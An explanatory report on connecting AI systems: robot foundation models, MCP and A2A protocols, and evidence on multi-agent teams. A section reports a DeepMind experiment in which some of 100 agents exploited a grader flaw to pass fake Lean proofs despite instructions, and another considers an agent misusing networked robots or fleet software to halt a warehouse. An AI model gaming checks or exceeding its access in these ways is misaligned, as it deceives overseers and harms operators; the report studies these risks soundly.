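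Few of the robots in this fleet use general-purpose models. Amazon says its robot model FAR-1 runs in about 500 machines. The company has also announced that it has deployed its millionth robot, so FAR-1 controls roughly one robot in 2,000.

Announcements are also a poor guide to which systems stay in use. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay as a system that coordinated several robotic arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the article saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, although it is keeping the underlying technology.

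Specialists have advantages in a warehouse. A cart-moving robot needs wheels and a strong motor, and being able to fold shirts wouldn't help it. Language is changing how people direct these machines faster than it is changing the work they do. Amazon is testing a new Proteus that accepts instructions in ordinary English and plans its own route and timing. It will understand a much wider range of sentences than the old one but will still move carts. Deployment in Europe is expected in the first half of 2027.

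### Why robots have less to learn from

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the main obstacle a "data gap". In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. No comparable dataset of robot movements exists. The internet has plenty of videos of people turning keys, but a video doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed or what commands would make a robot's joints reproduce the motion.

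Robot training datasets are growing quickly. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) put the training data for π0, the first model in Physical Intelligence's series, at about 10,000 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements. Robot time is expensive, so Xiaomi used UMI devices, which are grippers that people hold while doing a task. Other developers use first-person video, and Nvidia trained GR00T N1.7 on 20,000 hours of it.

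A hundred thousand hours is a little over 11 years, which leaves a gap of nearly 9,000 to one on Goldberg's scale. The ratio exaggerates the problem, because an hour of movement and an hour of reading contain different kinds of information, and because a vision-language-action model starts with what it learned in earlier training. Gemma had learned what a potato looks like before Physical Intelligence trained it on any robot data.

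Web data seems to help the model more with recognising things than with moving them, though. Kadam and Parsa describe an experiment on π0.5 in which web data mainly helped the robot with objects missing from its robot data, and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Data from other robots and other places made an important difference in unseen homes. This supports Goldberg's view that text and pictures can't fill the gap by themselves. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then learning from the data they collect at work. π0.7 was trained partly on the specialists' recordings, which suggests that this could work.

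Companies reply that robot models now improve with scale, as language models did. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six or seven billion continued to benefit. The company relates this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and dexterity, which people find effortless, take more computation than abstract reasoning. Generalist also claims that a later model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. That would be a large improvement on six hours of practice, but the two figures come from different tasks and robots, and the 12-second figure comes from the company selling the model.

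Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks more hours of the same data won't be enough. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he argues that human dexterity depends on touch, and that companies are trying to teach robots dexterity from recordings that contain almost no touch data. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, which detect when an object begins to slip, so people tighten their grip before they see anything move. Brooks adds that researchers had decades of experience capturing sound and images before neural networks learned from them, but have no similar experience with touch.

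His argument is strongest for machines with human-like hands. The robots running π0.7 had simple grippers with two flat jaws, and the model's inputs were camera images and joint positions, with no touch signal. They still folded shirts, peeled vegetables and made espresso, so a lot of useful work needs less touch than one might expect. Finding a key in a pocket does need touch, because a camera can't see the key. Amazon seems to agree that touch matters on crowded shelves, since its Vulcan robot can feel objects as well as see them.

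### Can a general-purpose model run a robot directly?

In November 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had closed its stand-alone robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the researchers moved to the company's main research group and the hardware engineers to its applied division. OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, and one of its founders later cited a shortage of robot data as a reason. This time the company said that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be applied directly to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

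Pressure to cut costs may also explain OpenAI's decision. The company had a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and had already dropped other projects. It denies that it is retreating and still plans to show its own humanoid robot in 2027. Shao calls Astra's performance on robots surprising, which is weaker evidence than a success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

A large general-purpose model has trouble controlling joints directly because it may take several seconds to answer, while an arm needs 20 to 50 commands per second. Developers usually give the large model the decisions that can wait a few seconds and leave the movements to a faster system. The large model can write a program for the robot, or choose from a list of skills as in Google's SayCan system of 2022.

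Google's Gemini Robotics models fall between a general-purpose model and a specialist. Google started with Gemini and trained it further to output movements. Kadam and Parsa write that the first version kept the large network in a data centre and a smaller one, which produced the movements, on the robot. Gemini Robotics 1.5 alternates between written reasoning and actions, and it transfers skills between two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid called Apollo. These models cover several types of robot and many tasks, but they needed robot data. OpenAI's claim for Astra is stronger because it concerns a model the company built for other work.

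The two best-known public experiments date from 2025, before Astra. In *Project Fetch*, Anthropic divided eight employees who weren't robotics experts into two teams, and only one team could use Claude. Both teams had to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller and later with their own programs. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball entirely by itself.

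The experiment had one team on each side, so the difference could easily be due to the people. It also measured how much Claude helped human programmers and did not test Claude running the robot alone. It is more telling that Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and reading its sensors, which anyone who wants to control an unfamiliar machine has to do first.

For *Butter-Bench*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on practical jobs, put models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner. It gave them household errands that led up to delivering butter to a person. The robot was deliberately simple, so poor dexterity could not explain failures. The models had to plan a route, work out which package probably contained butter and wait for the person to take it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged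 95%. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for reasoning about robots did no better than the ordinary one.

*Butter-Bench* is good evidence that movement is not the only thing holding robots back. In 2025, general-purpose models were also bad at planning, even when the robot was easy to control. Models have since become much better at using computers and solving visual puzzles, and OpenAI's decision suggests that robot planning has improved too, so it would be unwise to quote the 40% figure as a description of Astra.

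### What an agent could make a robot do over a network

An agent can control a robot over the internet only if the robot accepts commands from a network and the agent has permission or a way around needing it. Many factory arms don't accept such commands. But connected robots are becoming more common, because the largest models don't fit easily inside the machine. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers control their own robots with models running in the company's data centres.

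Delay is a manageable problem. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to cross an ocean and return. If the connection fails, the robot has at most a second of commands left at its usual speed. These limits are acceptable for folding a shirt but not for catching a falling glass.

An agent that took over a robot could do only what the robot's commands allow. With a Proteus, it could send a cart to the wrong dock or block an aisle, but it could not open a box, because Proteus has no arm. In a widely shared video, robots followed a smaller one out of a Shanghai showroom, but even that only required them to cross a floor.

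An agent can do far more with a robot that has a vision-language-action model, because the robot accepts instructions in ordinary sentences. The agent could take the place of the human coach in the air-fryer experiment and guide the robot through a job it can't do from a single instruction. Together, the two systems could do more than either could alone. The agent would still be limited to movements that the robot's model can produce, and the robot would probably fail often on unfamiliar tasks.

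Earlier robot models tended to ignore instructions that went against their training, so a robot that had always put dishes in the washing-up bin would keep doing so. When Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, it was much more likely than the older models to comply. This makes the robot more useful but removes an accidental safeguard, because it would follow a harmful instruction just as readily unless something else stopped it.

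An agent might do more damage through the software that manages a whole fleet. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes DeepFleet, a model that helps assign tasks to warehouse robots and route them around congestion. Someone who controlled such software could halt a warehouse without making any robot do anything outside its normal job.

Some limits on a robot don't depend on its AI. An agent can't make an arm lift more than its motors allow or keep a robot running on an empty battery. Industrial robots also have emergency stops that cut power to the motors through separate circuits, so a person next to the machine can stop it whatever commands arrive over the network.

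## How are separate AI systems connected?

An agent can direct a robot over a network only because engineers have given the robot an address and a set of commands. Any two AI systems need five things before they can combine their abilities:

1. A channel between them, such as an internet connection.
2. A shared format, so that one system's output can serve as the other's input.
3. A way to find each other, which means an address and some description of what is there.
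4. Permission to act, usually an access key from whoever owns the receiving system.
5. An orchestrator to divide up the work.

An image classifier has none of these by itself. It only outputs a list of probabilities, so it can't open a connection or send a request for help. On a photo-sorting website, ordinary software written by programmers receives each upload, shrinks it to the right size, runs the classifier and sends back a label. A motor controller is just as limited, since it takes in target positions and puts out electric currents.

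*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that agents remain isolated if they can't communicate, however skilled they are. For a long time, engineers had to connect each new combination of systems themselves. Two research projects from 2022 and 2023 gave part of that job to a language model.

### HuggingGPT: a language model hires specialists

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, used ChatGPT as the orchestrator for specialist models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. ChatGPT handled only text at the time. The specialists could caption a picture or turn text into speech, but none of them could plan. HuggingGPT worked in four stages:

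1. ChatGPT received the user's request, a list of allowed task types and some worked examples. It output a list of tasks in JSON, a standard way of writing structured data as text. Each entry gave the type of task, an ID number, the IDs of any tasks that had to come first, and the inputs.
2. For each task, software picked out the Hugging Face models of the right type and ranked them by number of downloads. ChatGPT read the descriptions of the top few and chose one.
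3. Software ran the chosen models, several at once where possible. If a task needed the result of an earlier one, the plan contained a placeholder, and the software replaced it with the actual result.
4. ChatGPT received all the results and wrote an answer for the user.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a person in an existing picture, and a spoken description of the new picture. ChatGPT split the request into six tasks, including pose detection, image generation, captioning and speech. It correctly put pose detection before image generation, which needed the pose as an input.

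Shen and colleagues had people judge the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the orchestrator, it resolved 63% of them. The rate fell to 16% with Vicuna-13b, a smaller open model, and to 7% with Alpaca-13b. The same specialist models were available each time, so the difference came from the orchestrator. Complicated plans were difficult even for GPT-4. On 46 complex requests with correct plans written by experts, its accuracy was 41% when the tasks formed a simple chain and 58% when they branched.

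HuggingGPT connected narrow systems, but they didn't meaningfully coordinate with one another. The captioning model received a picture and output a sentence, as it would have done alone. ChatGPT and some ordinary software did everything else.

### SayCan: a language model chooses a robot's next move

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected Google's language model PaLM to a wheeled robot with one arm. PaLM's training text included a great deal about kitchens, but the model had no camera view of the one the robot was in. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink might suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help a robot that can't operate one.

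The robot had a list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge". For every skill, the system, called SayCan, multiplied two numbers:

score = p(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × p(the skill succeeds, given the current scene)

PaLM rated each skill's usefulness by how likely its label was as the next line of a plan. A separate network, which had learned from earlier attempts which skills tend to work in which situations, estimated the chance of success from the robot's camera image. Multiplying the two numbers makes sense if a failed skill contributes nothing, because the robot then makes progress only when it picks the right skill and carries it out. The robot performed the skill with the highest combined score, software added its label to the plan, and the process repeated until "done" scored highest.

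As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of sight. PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 for usefulness, but the chance of success is only 0.2, so the score is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. "Find a sponge" gets 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for success. Its score is higher, at 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8, which would raise that skill's score to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

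Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 84% of them and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and completed 60%. Planning was therefore only slightly worse in the real kitchen, while the robot's physical performance declined more.

Ahn and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. On 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as whether the robot was already holding the can, it fell from 64% to 18%. When they instead removed PaLM and gave the full instruction directly to the robot's own control network, the robot completed none of the 101 instructions.

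SayCan could choose only from a list of skills that people had compiled. Adding a skill was easy, but the robot still had to perform it well. After the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly but completed only a third of them.

### The Model Context Protocol

Both of these projects needed custom software. An agent protocol reduces that work by giving everyone the same message format. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese trade article, describes the saving. Connecting n models to m services one pair at a time requires n × m connections, while a shared format requires only about n + m. For 20 models and 500 services, that is 520 pieces of software instead of 10,000.

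The most widely used format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its co-creator David Soria Parra pitched the idea to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released it that November. Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026).

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an AI application that calls them. The server provides a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. A tool can be an AI model, a calendar or a database. An engineer could turn the old French-to-English translator into an MCP tool by writing a small server that accepts French text, runs the translator and returns the English. The translator would not change, and it still could not call any tools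 itself.

The same method works for robots. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe ROS MCP, which lets an agent direct robots that run on the Robot Operating System, a common set of robot software, without changing the robots' code. They also mention Stack-chan, a small desk robot that is its own MCP server.

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the July 2026 revision of the protocol and gave a sample request that runs a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The request contains an ID number, the protocol version, the tool's name and inputs, and the name of the application making the call. Some of this information also appears in the request's headers, so a gateway (a program that filters traffic) can block calls to a particular tool without reading the rest of the message.

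In MCP, the client starts every exchange, and a server may ask the user a question only while handling a request from that client. The preview of the July revision made this restriction on servers a requirement, after it had previously been only a recommendation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that follows the protocol therefore can't contact an agent unprompted.

### Agent2Agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects AI agents to each other. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols.

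Agents discover each other through agent cards. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), a card is a structured description of what an agent can do and how to reach it, and another agent can read it and delegate a task without a person arranging the handover. A message holds text, files or structured data. The receiving agent can answer at once or open a task, which has its own ID and a status such as "working" or "completed".

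Calling a tool runs one defined operation, whereas an agent given a task by another agent plans its own steps and may take hours to complete them. The two agents don't share internal memory, so the one that delegated the task sees the messages and the result but not necessarily how the other produced it.

An agent can use a card only if it knows where to find it. A person can enter the address by hand, or the agent can check a standard location on a company's website or search a directory. No single directory covers all agents, and Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (April 2026) still listed merging separate registry efforts as future work. Similarly, an MCP client needs a server's address before it can ask what the server offers.

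### One request from start to finish

Suppose an office worker types, "Send the signed contract to our Lyon office by courier." This example is invented, but its steps follow the two protocols.

1. The worker's agent already has a list of tools from the company's MCP server. One of them looks up office addresses.
2. The model outputs a call to that tool with the input "Lyon". Ordinary software turns the call into an MCP request and attaches an access token, which proves that the worker may use the address book.
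3. The server checks the token, searches a database and returns the address. The software adds it to the model's input.
4. None of the company's tools can book a courier, but an administrator has approved a courier firm's agent. The worker's agent reads its card, which lists "book a collection" and the way to log in.
5. The worker's agent sends an A2A message with both addresses and a deadline. The courier's agent opens a task and uses its own MCP tools to look for a free van.
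6. The courier's booking tool needs someone to accept a price of €40. Instead of a result, it returns a reply marked "input required". The courier's agent passes the question back, the worker approves, and the courier's agent repeats the original call with her answer attached.
7. The booking goes through. The courier's agent marks the task as completed and returns a collection time, which the worker's agent shows her.

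Language models made the choices in this chain, while ordinary software carried the messages and checked the permissions. People had also made some decisions in advance, such as which courier to approve and what the worker's token would allow. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how, in a large company, an administrator authorises a connection once and employees get access according to their existing groups.

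### What the protocols leave to others

Neither protocol can establish that the system at the other end is honest or competent. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards. The digital signature lets the reader check who issued a card and whether anyone has altered it since, but a fraudulent courier could still validly sign its own card.

MCP's identity checks come mostly from existing web standards, mainly OAuth, which lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The July revision fixed a flaw that let a client confuse one login service with another. These checks establish that an agent has permission to use a tool, but they don't show whether the user wanted that particular use. The application name in a request is even weaker evidence, because a developer can enter any name.

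Permissions can also extend further than anyone intended. In tests by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, agents trusted other agents on the same internal network by default, according to the French news article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*.

Payment has its own standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google Cloud and PayPal use alongside A2A. Two shopping agents can settle on a product and a price over A2A, and AP2 then provides proof that the customer agreed to pay. More than 60 payment and financial organisations supported AP2 by April 2026.

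### How widely people use them

Developers downloaded MCP's software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million a year earlier, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. About nine-tenths of the 5 billion downloads since launch came in the past year.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many systems are connected, because automated build systems fetch the same kit repeatedly and a developer can download one and never finish the product. Counts of actual use are better, though they come from organisations with an interest in the protocol's success. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, though the January level may have been very small. Miro (2026), which makes an online whiteboard, counted more than 16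 million calls to its server from 15 AI applications between February and September. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries each month.

Most of this activity connects a general-purpose model to ordinary software. It is good evidence that agents can access many more tools than they could in 2024, but it reveals little about how often AI systems work with each other.

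A2A would be the place to look for that, but there is less evidence there. More than 150 organisations support it, but support can mean anything from a statement in a press release to a finished product. The clearest examples are on phones. Huawei uses A2A to connect its assistant, Celia, with the agents inside other companies' apps, and WeChat is adding it so that people can start messages and calls through an assistant.

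### Connections that agents find for themselves

People designed all the connections described so far, whether by writing the server, publishing the card or approving the courier. An agent with a web browser can also connect to systems that nobody prepared for it. For example, if a website identifies dog breeds from visitors' photographs, an agent can upload a photograph and read the label. The agent is then using a narrow image classifier without MCP, A2A or any arrangement with the site's owner.

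A general-purpose model can meet several of the five requirements itself. It can find the site with a search engine, read the instructions, write a short program to convert a file into the right format and decide what to do with the result. Engineers had to do all of this for the old translator and the old factory arm. Protocols make connection easier and more reliable, but a capable agent can often manage without them. Companies that build agents sometimes prefer to do without protocols. The same French article reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, announced in March 2026 that it was dropping MCP internally in favour of ordinary web interfaces.

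What the model can't supply is the channel and the permission, so offline factory arms and locked databases stay out of reach.

It is hard to say how much of the internet an agent can reach by each route, but some counts exist for the designed route. Anthropic listed over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory in July 2026. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 connectors were available for Claude in November, which probably includes servers outside that directory. The Linux Foundation had already counted over 10,000 published servers of all kinds in December 2025. The web has far more domain names, in the hundreds of millions, but a single server for a search engine or a large database can give an agent access to an enormous amount of material.

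There seems to be no comparable count for the open web. In principle, an agent with a browser can open any page that a person can open without an account, which covers far more sites than MCP does. Acting on those sites is harder than reading them, because many require a login, a payment or a test meant to block automated programs, and today's agents are slow and unreliable at using pages designed for people.

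MCP can also connect an agent to systems that outsiders can't open in a browser. Anthropic is testing "tunnels" that connect Claude to servers inside a company's private network without exposing those servers to the public internet. An agent may therefore have access to a firm's payroll system but no MCP connection to a local bakery's website.

An operator can list and switch off the connections that people designed, but those an agent finds for itself are harder to track. Agents have set up message boards that nobody planned, for example. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that agents in the markets they propose get outside data through vetted gateways instead of direct web access. That would make an agent's connections much easier to check, but the agent could no longer use a helpful website that nobody had thought to approve.

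## Do connected systems do better than one working alone?

Groups of AI agents sometimes do better than a single agent, but often do worse. Groups do best on work that divides into separate parts, such as searching many documents at once. When each step depends on the last, a single agent using the same amount of computation usually does better. Nearly all the evidence concerns general-purpose models, and most of it concerns copies of one model, so it is much weaker evidence about teams of narrow systems.

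### The arithmetic

Errors accumulate along a chain of AI systems, as they did in the older software that described photographs aloud. If a job has five steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). With twenty steps, it succeeds 36% of the time. Splitting a job among several systems can add places where it can fail, because one system may misread what another passes on. If five agents do one step each, and each of the four handovers works 98% of the time, the success rate drops from 77% to 71%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that nothing repairs them. Real agents can often notice a failed step and try again, so a chain may do better than these figures suggest.

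Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the chance of at least one success, as on HumanSightBench, where models had three tries at each question. If one attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. But a user needs one answer, and picking one of the three at random lowers the success rate back to 50%. Voting helps only if each agent is right more often than wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of three agents is right 65% of the time if each agent is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

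To get the full 87.5%, the group needs a checker that can always tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose the checker passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in five, and the user takes the first answer that passes. The success rate is then 78%, and the user gets a wrong answer about 16% of the time. Even with a thousand attempts, the success rate can't rise above 83%, because a wrong answer will sometimes pass first.

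Some fields have very good checkers. Programmers can run tests on code, and mathematicians can use Lean, software that verifies a proof step by step, but nothing similar exists for a business plan.

Copies of one model also break the assumption of independence. If three copies succeed or fail together on half of all tasks, and independently on the rest, at least one succeeds 69% of the time instead of 87.5%. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of copies making the same choices. When 30 agents running the same model began building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

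Agents that behave alike can also overload the resources they share. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects behaviour to vary more outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and underlying models.

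### Where groups have helped

In June 2025 Anthropic described a research assistant in which one Claude agent plans a search and starts several others to follow different leads at once. The company reported that this group did about 90% better than a single agent on an internal test. The group also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also cites this token use. A system that reads more pages should find more facts, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from working together rather than from the extra computing.

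Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same total budget. On financial analysis, a group with an orchestrator still did much better, averaging 63.1% compared with 34.9% for a single agent. One agent in the group looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations. None had to wait for another's result, and the orchestrator combined their findings at the end.

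Anthropic ran a similar comparison in which newer models searched for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one version, each agent worked alone on an assigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. With Claude Mythos Preview, the separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the group found 266 using 27 million.

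The group's apparent threefold advantage per token came mainly from being able to choose where to search. About half of the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the code that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so together they found more than either did alone.

The largest groups have worked on mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two results. The first, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim from 1859 that certain points of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of the points, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to more than 66%. It coordinated about 60 other agents and produced 31 million tokens of mathematics.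 People then condensed the argument, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

The second result, from OpenAI in September, is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. The proof covers versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, and mathematicians were still reviewing it when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote.

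Neither result included a comparison with a single agent, so it is hard to tell what the groups added. One clear benefit was speed. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed about 100 years to do the same amount of work, though much of that work may have been duplicated. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He gave most of the credit to individual agents' ability to work on a problem for a long time.

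Gusev and Bernal Neira also gave each of several groups of ordinary coding agents a research area, mostly in optimisation and physical science, and told them to make progress. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, draft papers and proofs than the two researchers could check, so adding agents would only have increased the backlog. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked.

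### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows what can happen when a group's checker fails. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues posted the case study in September 2026, according to tbreak. They asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. The agents could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library. Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, that software added to the library every proof that passed the automatic grader.

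In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off fake proofs as real ones. These went into the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method. Over the next 27 minutes, the group got the remaining 34 problems marked as solved. The agents' instructions had forbidden cheating and warned that a fake would earn no credit.

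The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 9% of the agents used the flaw without hesitation and 5% used it after first refusing. Another 24% objected, for example by warning other agents or filing complaints, but nobody monitored the complaints channel. The other 62% never noticed. Each problem closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents kept losing problems to the cheats. The behaviour recurred in independent runs.

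The agents shared a library so that one agent's discovery could help the rest, and knowledge of the flaw spread the same way. With separate agents, the cheating would probably have spread much more slowly. But the objectors also relied on the library to inspect the fake proofs, and Paglieri and colleagues argue that cutting off communication would have removed this check. The agents in the experiment were 100 copies of one model, yet they reacted to the flaw in very different ways, which limits what one can infer from Anthropic's examples of identical behaviour.

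### Where groups do worse

Kim and colleagues ran the most careful comparison so far. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, first as single agents and then in four kinds of group:

- Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralised groups had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results.
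- Decentralised groups had no orchestrator, and the agents debated until they agreed.
- Hybrid groups had an orchestrator, but the agents could also message each other.

| Tasks | Single agent's average score | Best group design | Worst group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
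| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score. They average −0.3% across all tasks and designs, but that average is little help in choosing a design for a particular job.

The Minecraft tasks show how a group can do worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients into place and crafted the item. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only a third agent's step was necessary, and the messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

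Larger groups also take more turns to finish a task. Kim and colleagues fitted the average number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent averaged 7.2. On a fixed budget, each of the ten agents' turns has to be very short.

Kim and colleagues also found that groups rarely help once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, and it correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set when they tested it on two sets of tasks, command-line jobs and software repairs. However, their statistical evidence that the benefit of a group shrinks as the single agent improves is weaker than this suggests. Only the finding that groups, too, tend to score higher on tasks a single agent does well holds up under the strictest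 tests. A shrinking benefit is still reasonable to expect, since a better agent leaves less room for improvement, and it would mean that some of the measured gains from groups disappear as models get better.

They also report that independent groups "amplified" errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised groups by 4.4. These figures are easy to misread because they estimate the extra work that errors caused, based on records of the agents' activity, rather than the increase in failed tasks. Independent groups failed 63% of the tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed. Imas and colleagues repeat the figure of 17.2 without this qualification.

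The budgets in this study were also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial, whereas the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes produced about 13 million each. The software and command-line tests had only 20 tasks per combination, so individual scores could be off by about 20 percentage points. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now at least a year old.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, also found that working together is difficult. The study examined seven popular frameworks for building groups of agents. These groups often did little better than a single agent, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures. The study identified 14 types of failure. In one breakdown, about 42% of failures came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About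 37% came from agents misunderstanding each other or not passing on information, and the rest came from poor checking. An early version of the study tried giving the agents clearer roles and better orchestration, but this wasn't enough, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

*CooperBench* (2026) tests pairs of coding agents on more than 600 tasks. In each task, the two agents add different features to the same software. The features are compatible, but the agents may write conflicting code unless they agree on how to add them. The agents could message each other as they worked, but their success rate was on average 30% lower than when one agent wrote both features.

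### Have newer models fixed this?

No one seems to have published a rerun of *CooperBench* with late-2026 models. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game over 12 hours. Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often wrote conflicting code and then abandoned it. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but got few of them into the finished program.

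Newer models got most of their changes accepted, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a lot of work on shared code. The games were bad in every case, even when the agents had few conflicts, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Anthropic's clearest comparison with a single agent used groups of four agents, which had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, and all the facts together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models 17–36% of the time.

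Mythos 5 did far better than the older models, but even its groups lost information that a single agent would have used. This matters most when one agent could have read everything. If four companies each hold part of the evidence and won't share their databases, a group that is right 85% of the time may be the best system available.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Most of the failures came from how the agents corrected errors and reached agreement, rather than from an isolated mistake in the first round. Many began when the agents first saw each other's answers, and some groups suppressed a correct minority view. Because the study covered only failures, it doesn't show how often discussion makes an answer worse.

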